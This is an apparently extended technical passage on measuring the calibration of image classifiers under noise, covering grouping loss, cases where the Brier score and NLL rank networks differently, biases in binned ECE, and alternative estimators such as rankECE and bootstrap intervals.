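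Grouping loss and irreducible loss together make up the refinement part. For the Brier score, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among images with the same prediction. In the example, the true probability for each kind of image differs from the average by 0.2, so the grouping loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The top-label Brier score is 0.24, but it would be 0.20 if the network recognised the noise level and reported 0.8 or 0.4 accordingly.

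Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that neither perfect recalibration nor any reversible recalibration changes the grouping loss. Reducing it takes information beyond the confidence. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) uses the disagreement between the members of an ensemble, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. It fits one constant that works like a temperature and a second that scales the disagreement. In tests on text classification, this lowered NLL by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods. It might also help when a test set mixes clean and noisy images, but the experiments did not cover images.

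Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probability for an individual image. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They sort the network's answers into 15 bins by confidence, then use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions based on the features in the network's second-to-last layer. They build the tree with half the images and use the other half to measure how often the network is right in each region. If accuracy differs between a bin's regions by more than chance, the bin contains errors that cancel. They also subtract the variation that arises only because each bin covers a range of confidences.

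They tested pretrained networks on clean ImageNet images and on images with one severity-5 corruption each, chosen at random from all 19 types in ImageNet-C. The table gives some of the top-label Brier scores, with the clean value first and the corrupted value second.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration part | Lower bound on grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Large | 84.1% → 40.1% | 0.015 → 0.002 | 0.002 → 0.016 |
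| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% → 31.1% | 0.028 → 0.005 | 0.002 → 0.008 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% → 40.6% | 0.004 → 0.001 | 0.000 → 0.007 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% → 24.5% | 0.004 → 0.031 | −0.001 → 0.002 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% → 25.9% | 0.010 → 0.071 | −0.002 → 0.005 |

The small negative values arise because the estimate subtracts corrections for chance and binning. They mean that the method detected no grouping loss.

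ConvNeXt Large closely resembles the clean-to-noisy example. Its accuracy fell by more than half from clean to corrupted images, while its calibration part fell from 0.015 to 0.002. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from about 12 points to 4 or 5. Meanwhile, $a(1-a)$ rose from 0.134 to 0.240, about eight times as much as the calibration part fell. On the corrupted images, the detected grouping loss was also eight times the calibration part, so a user who checked only calibration would have missed the larger error.

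For ResNet-152, by contrast, the calibration part rose by 0.027, while $a(1-a)$ rose by only 0.015 because accuracy had fallen well below 50%. The share of the worsening in the score that comes from lost accuracy therefore depends on the network and on how far accuracy falls. In a top-label score, that share may even shrink as the network gets worse.

Mixing corruptions may also hide some grouping loss. When every image was corrupted with snow, the lower bound was 0.030 for ConvNeXt Large and 0.020 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.016 and 0.002 for mixed corruptions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that differences caused by one corruption may cancel those caused by another. They did not test Gaussian, shot or impulse noise separately, so the grouping loss under noise alone could be higher or lower than the figures in the table.

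The true grouping loss is probably much larger than these estimates. If a clean photograph fully determines the correct label, an ideal observer knows whether the network's answer is right, so $Q$ is either 0 or 1. The irreducible loss is then zero, and the whole refinement part is grouping loss. ResNet-152 misclassified 22% of the clean images, and its confidence did not separate all of them from the correctly classified ones, yet the method detected no grouping loss. The estimate includes only the differences that a simple tree can find in the network's features, so a low value is weak evidence that images with the same confidence are equally likely to be classified correctly.

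## When do the Brier score and NLL disagree with each other?

The Brier score and NLL are both strictly proper, but they can rank imperfect networks in opposite orders. This happens because they penalise confident mistakes very differently, and because the Brier score depends on how a network divides probability among the wrong classes, while NLL depends only on the probability of the true class.

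### Why proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently

Propriety determines which forecast gets the best expected score, but not how quickly the score worsens as forecasts move away from it. Hu and Kash (2025) point out in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* that proper scores agree on the perfect forecast but may treat imperfect ones differently.

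Two versions of a network can tie on the top-label Brier score while one has a better top-label log loss. Suppose both versions give the same set of answers, 90% of which are right, but one assigns each answer a confidence of 0.95 and the other assigns 0.85. The Brier score exceeds its minimum by the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.0025 for both. The log loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0.021 for the overconfident version and 0.011 for the underconfident one.

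Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that when two forecasts of a two-outcome event miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the less certain one has the better log loss. If the overestimate is slightly smaller than the underestimate, it has the better Brier score but can still have the worse log loss. In the example, any confidence between about 0.938 and 0.95 gives a better Brier score than 0.85 but a worse log loss.

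Top-label log loss favours underconfidence over an equal amount of overconfidence only where most answers are right. When two confidences are equally far from the accuracy, log loss favours the one closer to 0.5, which is not always the lower one. For example, if strong noise leaves a network right on only 10% of its answers, a confidence of 0.15 gives a better log loss than 0.05, although both are off by 0.05.

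### Penalties for confident mistakes

The table shows the penalty for one wrong answer at three levels of confidence. The full scores are calculated for 1,000 classes, with the remaining probability split evenly among the other 999.

| Confidence in the wrong answer | Top-label Brier | Top-label log loss | Full Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 2.30 | 1.810 | 9.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.61 | 1.980 | 11.51 |
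| 0.9999 | 1.000 | 9.21 | 2.000 | 16.12 |

The Brier penalty for a mistake levels off near its maximum, so the top-label score is only 2% higher at a confidence of 0.9999 than at 0.99. The top-label log loss doubles between those two confidences and keeps growing as the confidence approaches 1.

Raising the confidence of a correct answer from 0.99 to 0.9999 lowers its Brier score by only 0.0001 and its log loss by only 0.01. The higher confidence therefore improves the average Brier score only if fewer than about 1 in 200 answers are wrong, and the average log loss only if fewer than about 1 in 460 are wrong. A network that is wrong on 3 answers in 1,000 gets a better Brier score by reporting 0.9999 but a better log loss by reporting 0.99.

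### Two classifiers with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical classifiers are tested on 100 mildly noisy images, and each gets 85 right. Classifier A assigns a confidence of 0.85 to every prediction. Classifier B assigns 0.9999 to 80 predictions, 5 of which are wrong, and 0.5 to the other 20, 10 of which are wrong.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | Tie |
| ECE | 0 | 0.050 | A |
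| Top-label Brier score | 0.1275 | 0.100 | B |
| Top-label log loss | 0.423 | 0.599 | A |

B's total Brier score over the 100 images is almost exactly 10. The five confident mistakes contribute 5, the 20 uncertain answers contribute another 5 (0.25 each), and the 75 confident right answers contribute almost nothing. B's total log loss is 59.9, and the five mistakes account for 46.1 of it, or 77%. Each mistake adds as much log loss as 22 average images do for A.

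Unlike A, B separates reliable answers from unreliable ones. If B's confidence on the 80 images matched its accuracy there, 0.9375, its Brier score would be 0.097, its log loss 0.326 and its ECE zero. A's lead in log loss comes entirely from B's miscalibration. Recalibrating B on enough labelled noisy images could correct this, whereas A is already calibrated and would not improve.

The ranking also depends on how extreme B's confidence is. If B reported 0.99 instead of 0.9999, its Brier score would hardly change (0.099), but its log loss would fall to 0.376, below A's. Their log losses are equal when B reports about 0.996.

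### Probabilities of the wrong classes

The example used top-label scores. The full scores can also disagree, because only the Brier score depends on how the network divides probability among the wrong classes. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.2. If one wrong class gets the other 0.8, the Brier score for that image is 1.28. If two wrong classes get 0.4 each, it is 0.96. NLL is 1.61 in both cases.

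NLL can favour the more confident of two networks when the Brier score favours the other. Suppose both networks misclassify the same noisy ImageNet photograph. The first gives a wrong class 0.90 and the true class 0.05, and spreads the remaining 0.05 thinly over the other classes. The second gives the true class 0.01 and no class more than 0.02. The first has the better NLL (3.00 against 4.61) because it gave the true class five times the probability, but the second has the better Brier score (at most 1.00 against 1.71) because it gave no wrong class a high probability.

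A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more classes, the logarithmic score is the only proper score that is local, apart from versions of it shifted or scaled by constants. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with proving this for differentiable scores half a century earlier, and shows that the result holds without that condition.

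The theorem matters for papers that modify the Brier score. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) distinguishes full, top-label and true-class versions. The true-class version squares one minus the probability of the true class and ignores the other probabilities, so by the theorem it cannot be proper with three or more classes. If the true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, reporting them gives an expected score of 0.324, but reporting 0.667, 0.333 and 0 lowers it to 0.300, which is better.

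### What noise does to the tails

The effect of a confident mistake on NLL is easiest to see in the logits. With $c$ for the confidence, $z_{\max}$ for the top logit and $z_y$ for the logit of the true class, the softmax formula gives

$$-\ln p_y = -\ln c + (z_{\max} - z_y).$$

If the confidence in the top class stays the same, an image's NLL rises by 1 for each unit added to the gap between the top logit and the true class's logit. Noise can widen this gap by raising a wrong class's logit or by hiding the features that support the true class. Suppose a network has a mean NLL of 3.0 on 1,000 noisy images. On ten of them, it is almost certain of a wrong class and the gap is 10. If stronger noise widens the gap on those ten to 30 and the other predictions stay the same, the mean NLL rises to 3.2. The mean Brier score barely changes, because each of the ten images already had a Brier score of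 almost 2, the maximum.

NLL can also be high when the network isn't confident in any class, because it may spread most of its probability over many plausible classes and leave almost none for the true one. A high NLL on noisy images therefore doesn't by itself show that the network is overconfident.

Some researchers limit the NLL penalty by clipping, which replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum. *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples* (2018), for example, clips probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 before computing NLL. (Its "Brier error" is the square root of the true-class version described above, so it is not comparable with ordinary Brier scores.) A minimum of 0.001 caps the loss at 6.91 per image. A uniform guess over ImageNet's 1,000 classes also scores 6.91, so no network could do worse than guessing on ImageNet, however many confident mistakes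 it made.

The limits placed on predicted probabilities can also change which classifier has the lower NLL. With limits of 0.001 and 0.999, classifier B's NLL falls from 0.599 to 0.485, still worse than A's 0.423. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, it falls to 0.376, and B has the lower NLL. Software can also round a tiny probability for the correct class to exactly zero, which makes NLL infinite. Computing NLL directly from the logits avoids this.

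Label errors can raise NLL much more than the Brier score. If a network confidently recognises a dog in a photograph labelled "cat", both scores count its correct answer as a confident mistake. Suppose 1% of the labels in a test set are wrong and the network gives each wrong label a probability of 0.0001. Those images then add 0.092 to NLL and at most 0.02 to the Brier score. ImageNet-C keeps the original labels at every severity, so any label errors remain, but they add less to NLL as the network becomes less certain. This may hide a little of the damage that noise does.

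Label errors can also disrupt temperature scaling, since researchers usually choose the temperature that minimises NLL. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) tested this on medical images by adding 20% label errors to the data used for fitting. Ordinary temperature scaling then failed to calibrate the networks properly and sometimes made their calibration worse.

### Conflicts in published results

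In the ImageNet results of Ovadia and colleagues, last-layer dropout and temperature scaling are nearly tied. The table adds the lower and upper quartiles to the medians given earlier. All of these figures pool noise with other corruptions.

| Quartile | Brier: last-layer dropout | Brier: temperature scaling | NLL: last-layer dropout | NLL: temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.550 | 0.551 | 1.830 | 1.848 |
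| Median | 0.723 | 0.726 | 2.858 | 2.837 |
| Upper | 0.896 | 0.899 | 4.208 | 4.186 |

Last-layer dropout has the better Brier score throughout, but its NLL is better only at the lower quartile. A few more extreme mistakes on badly damaged images would produce this pattern. But all the differences are below 1% and could be due to chance. At the median, the Brier score and NLL disagree on only this one of the 15 pairs of ImageNet methods, and on none of the 21 pairs on CIFAR-10.

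The same researchers' test on advertisement clicks produced a larger conflict. Compared with the plain network, last-layer SVI had a slightly worse median Brier score (0.396 against 0.385) but a much better NLL (0.633 against 0.788). The order was the same at the 25th and 75th percentiles. Using SVI throughout the network gave a Brier score of 0.512 and an NLL of 7.479. Always predicting a 50% chance of a click would give a slightly better Brier score (0.5) but a far better NLL (0.69). About a quarter of the examples were clicks, so the scores for SVI throughout the network match those of a network that is almost certain nobody will ever click.

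*Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of satellite images, gives a clearer example of the Brier score and NLL disagreeing about image classifiers. The researchers took 16 encoders, which convert an image into numerical features, and trained a linear classifier on each encoder's features without changing the encoder. For 15 of the encoders, they also averaged the predictions of five such classifiers. The table shows this ensemble's scores minus those of a single uncorrected classifier, both measured on the same cloudy images, so a negative number means the ensemble did better.

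| Encoder | Cloud severity | Change in ECE | Change in Brier | Change in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-v2-300 | 1 | −0.009 | +0.050 | −0.579 |
| Prithvi-v2-300 | 3 | −0.026 | −0.006 | −2.168 |
| Prithvi-v2-300 | 5 | +0.027 | +0.066 | −3.293 |
| Panopticon | 5 | −0.015 | −0.011 | +0.149 |

At severity 5, the Brier score and NLL changed in opposite directions relative to the single classifier for five of the 15 ensembles, although some of the changes were tiny. The Prithvi ensemble was worse on ECE and the Brier score but far better on NLL. The Panopticon ensemble was better on ECE and the Brier score but worse on NLL.

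Averaging is a likely explanation for the Prithvi result. The mean of five probabilities is at least one-fifth of the largest, so the ensemble's loss on an image cannot exceed its best member's loss by more than $\ln 5$, or about 1.61. One member that gives the true class a reasonable probability is therefore enough to prevent an extreme loss, even if the ensemble still misclassifies the image. But the ensemble members were also trained with a different optimiser from the single classifier, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

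The two scores can also disagree when researchers adjust a network to improve one of them. *Shift Happens* (2021) studies ways to adjust a classifier's probabilities when some classes become more common and others rarer. Adjusting them to reduce NLL sometimes raised the Brier score, even when the method used the exact new class proportions.

None of these cases isolates noise on ImageNet, and no published study seems to document a conflict between the Brier score and NLL under Gaussian, shot or impulse noise alone. *Beyond Accuracy* tested a mixture of shot and Gaussian noise on satellite images. At severity 5, this noise reduced the encoders' average accuracy from 0.84 to 0.08, a larger drop than cloud caused, but the study gives the changes in Brier score and NLL only for cloud.

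### The case for each score

The main argument for NLL is that it measures how well a network predicted what happened. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) argues that other features of a forecast should not affect its score, and shows that non-local scores can rank a forecast lower even though it gave the actual outcome more probability. The photograph with true-class probabilities of 0.05 and 0.01 is an example. Du recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) also concludes that the quadratic score, of which the Brier score is a version, ranks forecasts worse than the logarithmic score does.

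Bickel notes that NLL (the logarithmic score) is the only score consistent with Bayes factors, which compare two models by the probabilities they assigned to the observed data. For two classifiers tested on $N$ images, the Bayes factor is $e^{N\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their average NLL.

NLL's heavy penalty for tiny probabilities can also be useful. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score when the difference between a very low and an extremely low probability matters. Suppose 1% of a group of scans show a disease, and a network gives every scan a 0.01% probability of disease. Its expected top-label log loss is 65% above the best possible, but its Brier score is only 1% above. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, observes that in safety-critical systems the right action may depend on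 unlikely outcomes with severe consequences.

Supporters of the Brier score disagree that only the outcome's probability should count. Bickel describes an argument by Friedman that a score should reward forecasts for being close to the true probabilities, as measured by a distance, which the quadratic score does. Nau replied that this requirement is hard to justify. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proves that only the quadratic score satisfies all four properties that the paper treats as desirable. The quadratic score also penalizes errors symmetrically, so reporting 0.9999 when the true probability is 0.99 gets the same penalty as reporting 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9999. The log loss penalizes the first error almost four times as much as the second.

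The Brier score does not depend on which wrong class received the probability. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist receives the same penalty as mistaking a pedestrian for a road sign, if the probabilities are otherwise equal. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, warns that the score's bounded penalty can also favour uninformative classifiers when some classes are rare. This matters less on ImageNet, where the classes are equally common.

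The Brier score's practical advantage is that a few images cannot dominate it. In the comparison of A and B, the Bayes factor favours A by about 46 million to one, largely because of five images. If B's confidence had been 0.99 instead of 0.9999, with the same answers, the factor would favour B by about 100 to one. If those five labels might be wrong, or if the user would act the same way at 0.99 confidence as at 0.9999, the Brier score ranks the models more reliably.

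## How far can an ECE measured on noisy images be trusted?

An ECE calculated from 50,000 noisy images and 15 bins is reliable enough to show that strong noise has made a network badly overconfident. ECE is much less reliable on small sets of images, or for comparing two networks whose ECEs differ by 0.01. Binning also introduces errors whose size changes as noise lowers accuracy and confidence.

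### The true error and its binned estimate

The true calibration error of a network is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P}) - \hat{P}\,\bigr|.$$

The true calibration error is the average difference between a confidence and the actual probability that an answer with that confidence is right. Nobody can calculate it directly from a test set, because nearly every image has its own confidence, such as 0.8137, and one answer is weak evidence of the accuracy at that confidence. Binning avoids this problem by treating nearby confidences as equal. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer to read the E in ECE as "estimated", to distinguish the binned figure from the true error.

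Binning causes two errors, and *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that an estimate has to account for both. One is that wide bins hide errors that cancel. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 0.5 to 0.6. Half of its answers have a confidence of 0.52 and are right 62% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.58 and are right 48% of the time. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.55, so it adds nothing to ECE, although the true error is 0.10. With unlimited images, this effect can only make ECE too low. (Cancellation among images with exactly the same confidence is grouping loss, which even the true calibration error leaves out.)

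The other error comes from having few images per bin, and it makes ECE too high. A classifier that always reports 0.5 and is right half the time has a true calibration error of zero, but in a bin of eight images it gets exactly four right only 27% of the time. Every other result adds to ECE, whether the classifier gets more or fewer than four right, because ECE uses the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence.

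The size of this bias is easiest to derive for the squared difference. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C$ the confidence and $n$ the number of images in the bin. The difference between the sample means of $C$ and $A$ equals the bin's true gap on average, and its variance is $\mathrm{Var}[C-A]/n$. The mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so the squared gap comes out too large by

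$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[C] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[C, A]}{n}.$$

Minderer and colleagues give this expression in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. In a narrow bin the confidences hardly vary, so the bias is close to $\mathrm{Var}[A]/n = a(1-a)/n$, where $a$ is the accuracy in the bin. The bias is smaller for more accurate networks, as long as their accuracy is above 50%. A higher covariance between confidence and correctness also reduces the bias.

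The table shows the ordinary ECE to expect from a classifier that gives every image the same confidence, when its images are split at random into bins of equal size.

| Images per bin | Accuracy 0.90, confidence 0.90 | Accuracy 0.50, confidence 0.50 | Accuracy 0.50, confidence 0.52 | Accuracy 0.50, confidence 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.086 | 0.137 | 0.142 | 0.164 |
| 400 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.100 |
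| 2,667 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| True error | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

For a calibrated classifier, the expected ECE is roughly $0.8\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. This bias grows by two-thirds as accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, then shrinks as accuracy falls further. Noise can therefore raise a network's ECE without changing its calibration.

The bias is largest when the network is well calibrated, as Roelofs and colleagues also found in simulations. When the true gap between confidence and accuracy is large, sampling noise rarely reverses its sign, so overestimates and underestimates average out. With 400 images per bin, a true error of 0.10 gives an ECE of 0.100, but a true error of zero gives 0.020. The ECEs of about 0.16 for a ResNet-50 on Gaussian and shot noise therefore mostly reflect real miscalibration, while a small ECE may be largely due to sampling noise.

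### When more bins reverse the result

Minderer and colleagues showed that this bias can reverse a conclusion. They applied temperature scaling to BiT networks that differed in size and amount of pretraining, then measured each network's ECE on 40,000 clean ImageNet photographs. They used 15, 100 and 5,000 bins (2,667, 400 and 8 images per bin).

The relationship between ECE and classification error was nearly linear, but its direction depended on the number of bins. The more accurate networks had higher ECEs with 15 bins but lower ECEs with 5,000, because with 5,000 bins the less accurate networks had more apparent error. The ECEs with 5,000 bins were roughly 0.06 to 0.12, about as large as the apparent errors in the first row of the table above.

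Minderer and colleagues recommend looking at accuracy and ECE together. The set of networks that no other network beat on both measures rarely changed with the number of bins, even when the ranking by ECE did. Their experiment used only clean images, but the same bias affects comparisons between noise severities, because noise lowers accuracy much more than switching networks does.

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias from ECE, and reports more accurate estimates on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The paper calls this correction heuristic for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute differences. Roelofs and colleagues propose instead increasing the number of equally filled bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next.

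Roelofs and colleagues tested this "sweep" by using it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of ten networks. The choice matched the one based on a more careful estimate of the true calibration error for seven networks, compared with three when they used ordinary ECE. The sweep assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Their justification for this assumption sets aside changes in the image distribution, so the assumption needs checking on noisy images.

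### Equal-width and equal-mass bins under noise

Equal-width bins each cover the same range of confidence, and equal-mass bins each hold the same number of images. When noise lowers confidence, images move from the top equal-width bins into lower ones, whereas equal-mass bins change their edges.

In this example, a perfectly calibrated network classifies 2,000 test images. When the images are clean, 1,640 answers have confidence 0.95, and 40 answers fall at each of the nine lower levels (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.85). Noise changes this to 200 answers at each of the ten levels. The table gives the expected ECE with ten bins.

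| Images | Accuracy | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| Noisy | 0.50 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

Both kinds of bin give a higher ECE on the noisy images, although the true calibration error is zero in every case. With 50,000 images instead of 2,000, all four figures would be about a fifth as large.

Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins were less biased, but their study measured the root-mean-square version of ECE instead of ordinary ECE. Each occupied bin biases the squared error by its variance divided by the total number of images, so a bin of 40 images adds as much bias as a bin of 1,640 with the same variance. On the clean images in the example, this bias is 0.00084 with equal-width bins and 0.00036 with equal-mass bins. With ordinary ECE, the two kinds of bins have nearly the same bias. The advantage of equal-mass bins therefore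 depends partly on which version of ECE a study reports.

Equal-mass bins have a second advantage on clean images. Equal-width bins put 82% of these images in one bin, where overconfidence at 0.999 could cancel underconfidence at 0.92. Equal-mass bins would divide these images among several bins, but the lowest bin would stretch from 0.05 to 0.45. On noisy images the lowest bin is narrower, so less can cancel inside it. The edges of equal-mass bins also change with severity, so readers can compare bars across reliability diagrams only if they know the edges.

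### Top-label and class-wise ECE

Ordinary ECE pools all the predicted classes, so overconfident "cat" answers can cancel underconfident "dog" answers with the same confidence. Noise could produce this pattern if it pulled predictions towards a few classes.

A class-wise ECE can detect such errors, but studies use the name for different calculations. One version bins the probabilities of a single class over all images, compares them with how often that class occurs in each bin, and averages the results over the classes. The probabilities of each class are small on average, so with $K$ classes this version cannot exceed $2/K$. On ImageNet the limit is 0.002, so a value of 0.001 is already half the maximum and is not comparable with a top-label ECE of 0.1.

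Another version calculates a top-label ECE separately for each predicted class. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so 15 bins hold three or four images each. With four images per bin, a perfectly calibrated network with 50% accuracy would have an expected ECE of 0.19. Noise can make the estimate even less reliable by leaving some classes with almost no predictions. Using fewer bins or grouping related classes would make it more reliable.

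### Pooling severities and types of noise

Errors can also cancel when researchers combine several sets of noisy images before calculating ECE, as Tomani and colleagues did. The table shows results for an invented network that gives only two levels of confidence, on 1,000 mildly noisy images and 1,000 strongly noisy ones.

| Test images | Answers at 0.8 | Their accuracy | Answers at 0.4 | Their accuracy | ECE |
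|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 800 | 0.90 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Strong noise | 200 | 0.40 | 800 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Both pooled | 1,000 | 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

The network is underconfident on the mild noise and overconfident on the strong noise. The two separate ECEs average 0.13, but the pooled ECE is only 0.03. At a confidence of 0.8, the two errors cancel completely. Errors on different types of noise can cancel in the same way.

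If the test sets are equally large and use the same bin edges, the ECE of the pooled images cannot exceed the average of the sets' separate ECEs. The pooled ECE measures calibration error for a user who meets exactly this mixture of images and cannot tell how noisy each one is, while the average gives the typical error at a known noise level. Ovadia and colleagues calculated a separate ECE for each corrupted test set, so their figures are not directly comparable with the pooled ECEs reported by Tomani and colleagues.

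Averaging ECEs from separate test sets does not remove the upward bias in each one, so a well-calibrated network tested on many small sets can have a misleadingly high average. Pooling the sets before computing ECE reduces the apparent error from small bins, because each bin then holds more images. Studies that report the average should keep each set large.

### Estimates without fixed bins

Every estimate of calibration error depends on an assumption. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, adapt an earlier theorem to show that no method can estimate squared calibration error accurately for all possible data, however many images it uses. If the confidences cover a range around 0.5, the average estimate can be off by 0.125 in the worst case, which occurs only when accuracy varies very irregularly with confidence. The alternatives to binning differ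 mainly in how they rule out this irregularity or limit its effect.

**Cumulative measures.** Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence:

$$S_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(A_i - C_i)$$

For a calibrated network, the graph of $S_k$ stays close to zero. It slopes downward where the network is overconfident and upward where it is underconfident. One summary is the graph's range, its highest point minus its lowest, counting the starting point of zero. The method assumes independent outcomes and distinct confidences but needs no bins.

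Chance still affects the graph, by an amount that depends on the total number of images. With 40,000 images at a confidence of 0.5, a calibrated network's graph has an expected range of about 0.004. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also provide significance tests.

Errors at different confidences can partly cancel in the range, so it is not an estimate of ECE. If a network is overconfident at every confidence, as it often is under noise, the range, the confidence gap and the true calibration error agree in a large sample. If the network changes once from underconfident to overconfident as confidence rises, the range is the larger of the two contributions and at least half of the true error. If the error changed sign many times, the range could be close to zero.

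Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on a ResNet-18's predictions on 1.28 million clean ImageNet training images. Binned errors were fairly stable on the full set, but within single classes of about 1,300 images they varied greatly with the number of bins. These binned errors weight each bin by its width instead of its number of images, so this result does not apply directly to ordinary ECE. They did not test corrupted images.

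**Fitted calibration curves.** Another approach fits a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence, then measures the curve's average distance from the diagonal. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) proves that ordinary ECE is a special case in which the curve consists of separate line segments, one per bin, all parallel to the diagonal. One can then choose the number of bins by cross-validation, fitting the segments to part of the test set and checking them on the rest.

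Choosing a curve means assuming something about its shape. A very flexible curve follows chance variations, while a rigid one misses real changes in accuracy. Kängsepp and colleagues compared types of curve on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, using one million of them to estimate the true curve. For top-label confidence, a continuous curve made of straight pieces had an average error of 0.0099, compared with 0.0142 for 15 equal-mass bins.

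The most accurate curve did not give the most accurate estimate of calibration error, because mistakes in the curve can cancel in the average. Beta calibration, a smoother family of curves, estimated the calibration error better. The main tests did not add noise to the images, and a family that suits clean images may not suit noisy ones.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) fits the curve on some images and evaluates it on others, which avoids the upward bias of using the same images for both. For top-label confidence, the method uses only whether the curve lies above or below the confidence. Each held-out image contributes confidence minus outcome if the curve lies below the confidence, and outcome minus confidence if it lies above. The estimate is the average of these differences.

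If the curve correctly shows everywhere whether confidence is above or below accuracy, the expected estimate equals the true error. Where the curve gets this wrong, the gap between them counts negatively, so the estimate cannot be too high on average. For the classifier that always reports 0.5 and is right half the time, the expected estimate is zero even with few images. The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence, which would help show where noise changes one into the other.

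Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists, so an estimator that tends to underestimate is a reasonable compromise. This estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for two-outcome problems in their benchmark, which used semi-synthetic data based on real classifiers. The benchmark was not designed to test image noise.

**The rank-based estimate.** Chatterjee and Barber's measure, rankECE, also starts by sorting the answers by confidence. It then multiplies the errors of neighbouring answers:

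$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(A_i - C_i)(A_{i+1} - C_{i+1})$$

Neighbouring images, when sorted by confidence, have almost the same confidence. If the network is calibrated at that level, their errors (confidence minus correctness, which is 1 or 0) are independent with mean zero, so the product of the two errors averages zero. If the network is overconfident by 0.1, the product averages 0.01. Averaging the products over all pairs therefore estimates the squared calibration error, and on average this estimate is never too high.

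The measured ECE can be too low by at most $(V+1)/N$, where $N$ is the number of images and $V$ is the total amount by which the gap between accuracy and confidence rises and falls along the confidence scale. If the gap changes steadily from −0.05 to 0.15, $V$ is 0.20, and with 50,000 images the shortfall is at most 0.000024. The method therefore assumes only that $V$ is small compared with $N$.

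The weakness of rankECE is random variation. With 40,000 images at a confidence of 0.5, its standard deviation for a calibrated network is 0.00125. An overconfidence of 0.10 gives an expected value of 0.01, which is eight times the standard deviation and easy to detect. An overconfidence of 0.02 gives only 0.0004, which would be too small to distinguish from random variation, although it would show clearly in the confidence gap. rankECE is therefore better suited to measuring the large errors that strong noise causes than to measuring small differences between networks.

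Chatterjee and Barber tested rankECE on simulations and on four language models that classify Amazon and Yelp reviews. RankECE was closer to the squared calibration error than binned estimates were, and the best number of bins differed between models. They did not test it on images. The method works for top-label confidence, which is a single number, but they leave extending it to the whole list of class probabilities as an open problem.

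### Attaching an uncertainty interval

The most general way to obtain an interval is the bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on random samples drawn from the test set with replacement. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) applies it to a different measure, which compares the mistakes of two classifiers. The study repeats the entire calculation for every sample, including the averaging over corruptions, and takes the central 95% of the results. The same approach works for an average ECE on ImageNet-C:

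1. Draw 50,000 of the original photographs with replacement.
2. Include every noisy version of each photograph as often as the photograph was drawn.
3. Calculate ECE for each type of noise and each severity, then average these values in the same way as in the original result.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The second step matters because the versions of one photograph are not independent. A dog that is hard to recognise at severity 2 will probably be hard to recognise at severity 3. Treating the versions as independent would usually make the interval too narrow. To compare two networks, researchers should use the same random draws of photographs for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their ECEs.

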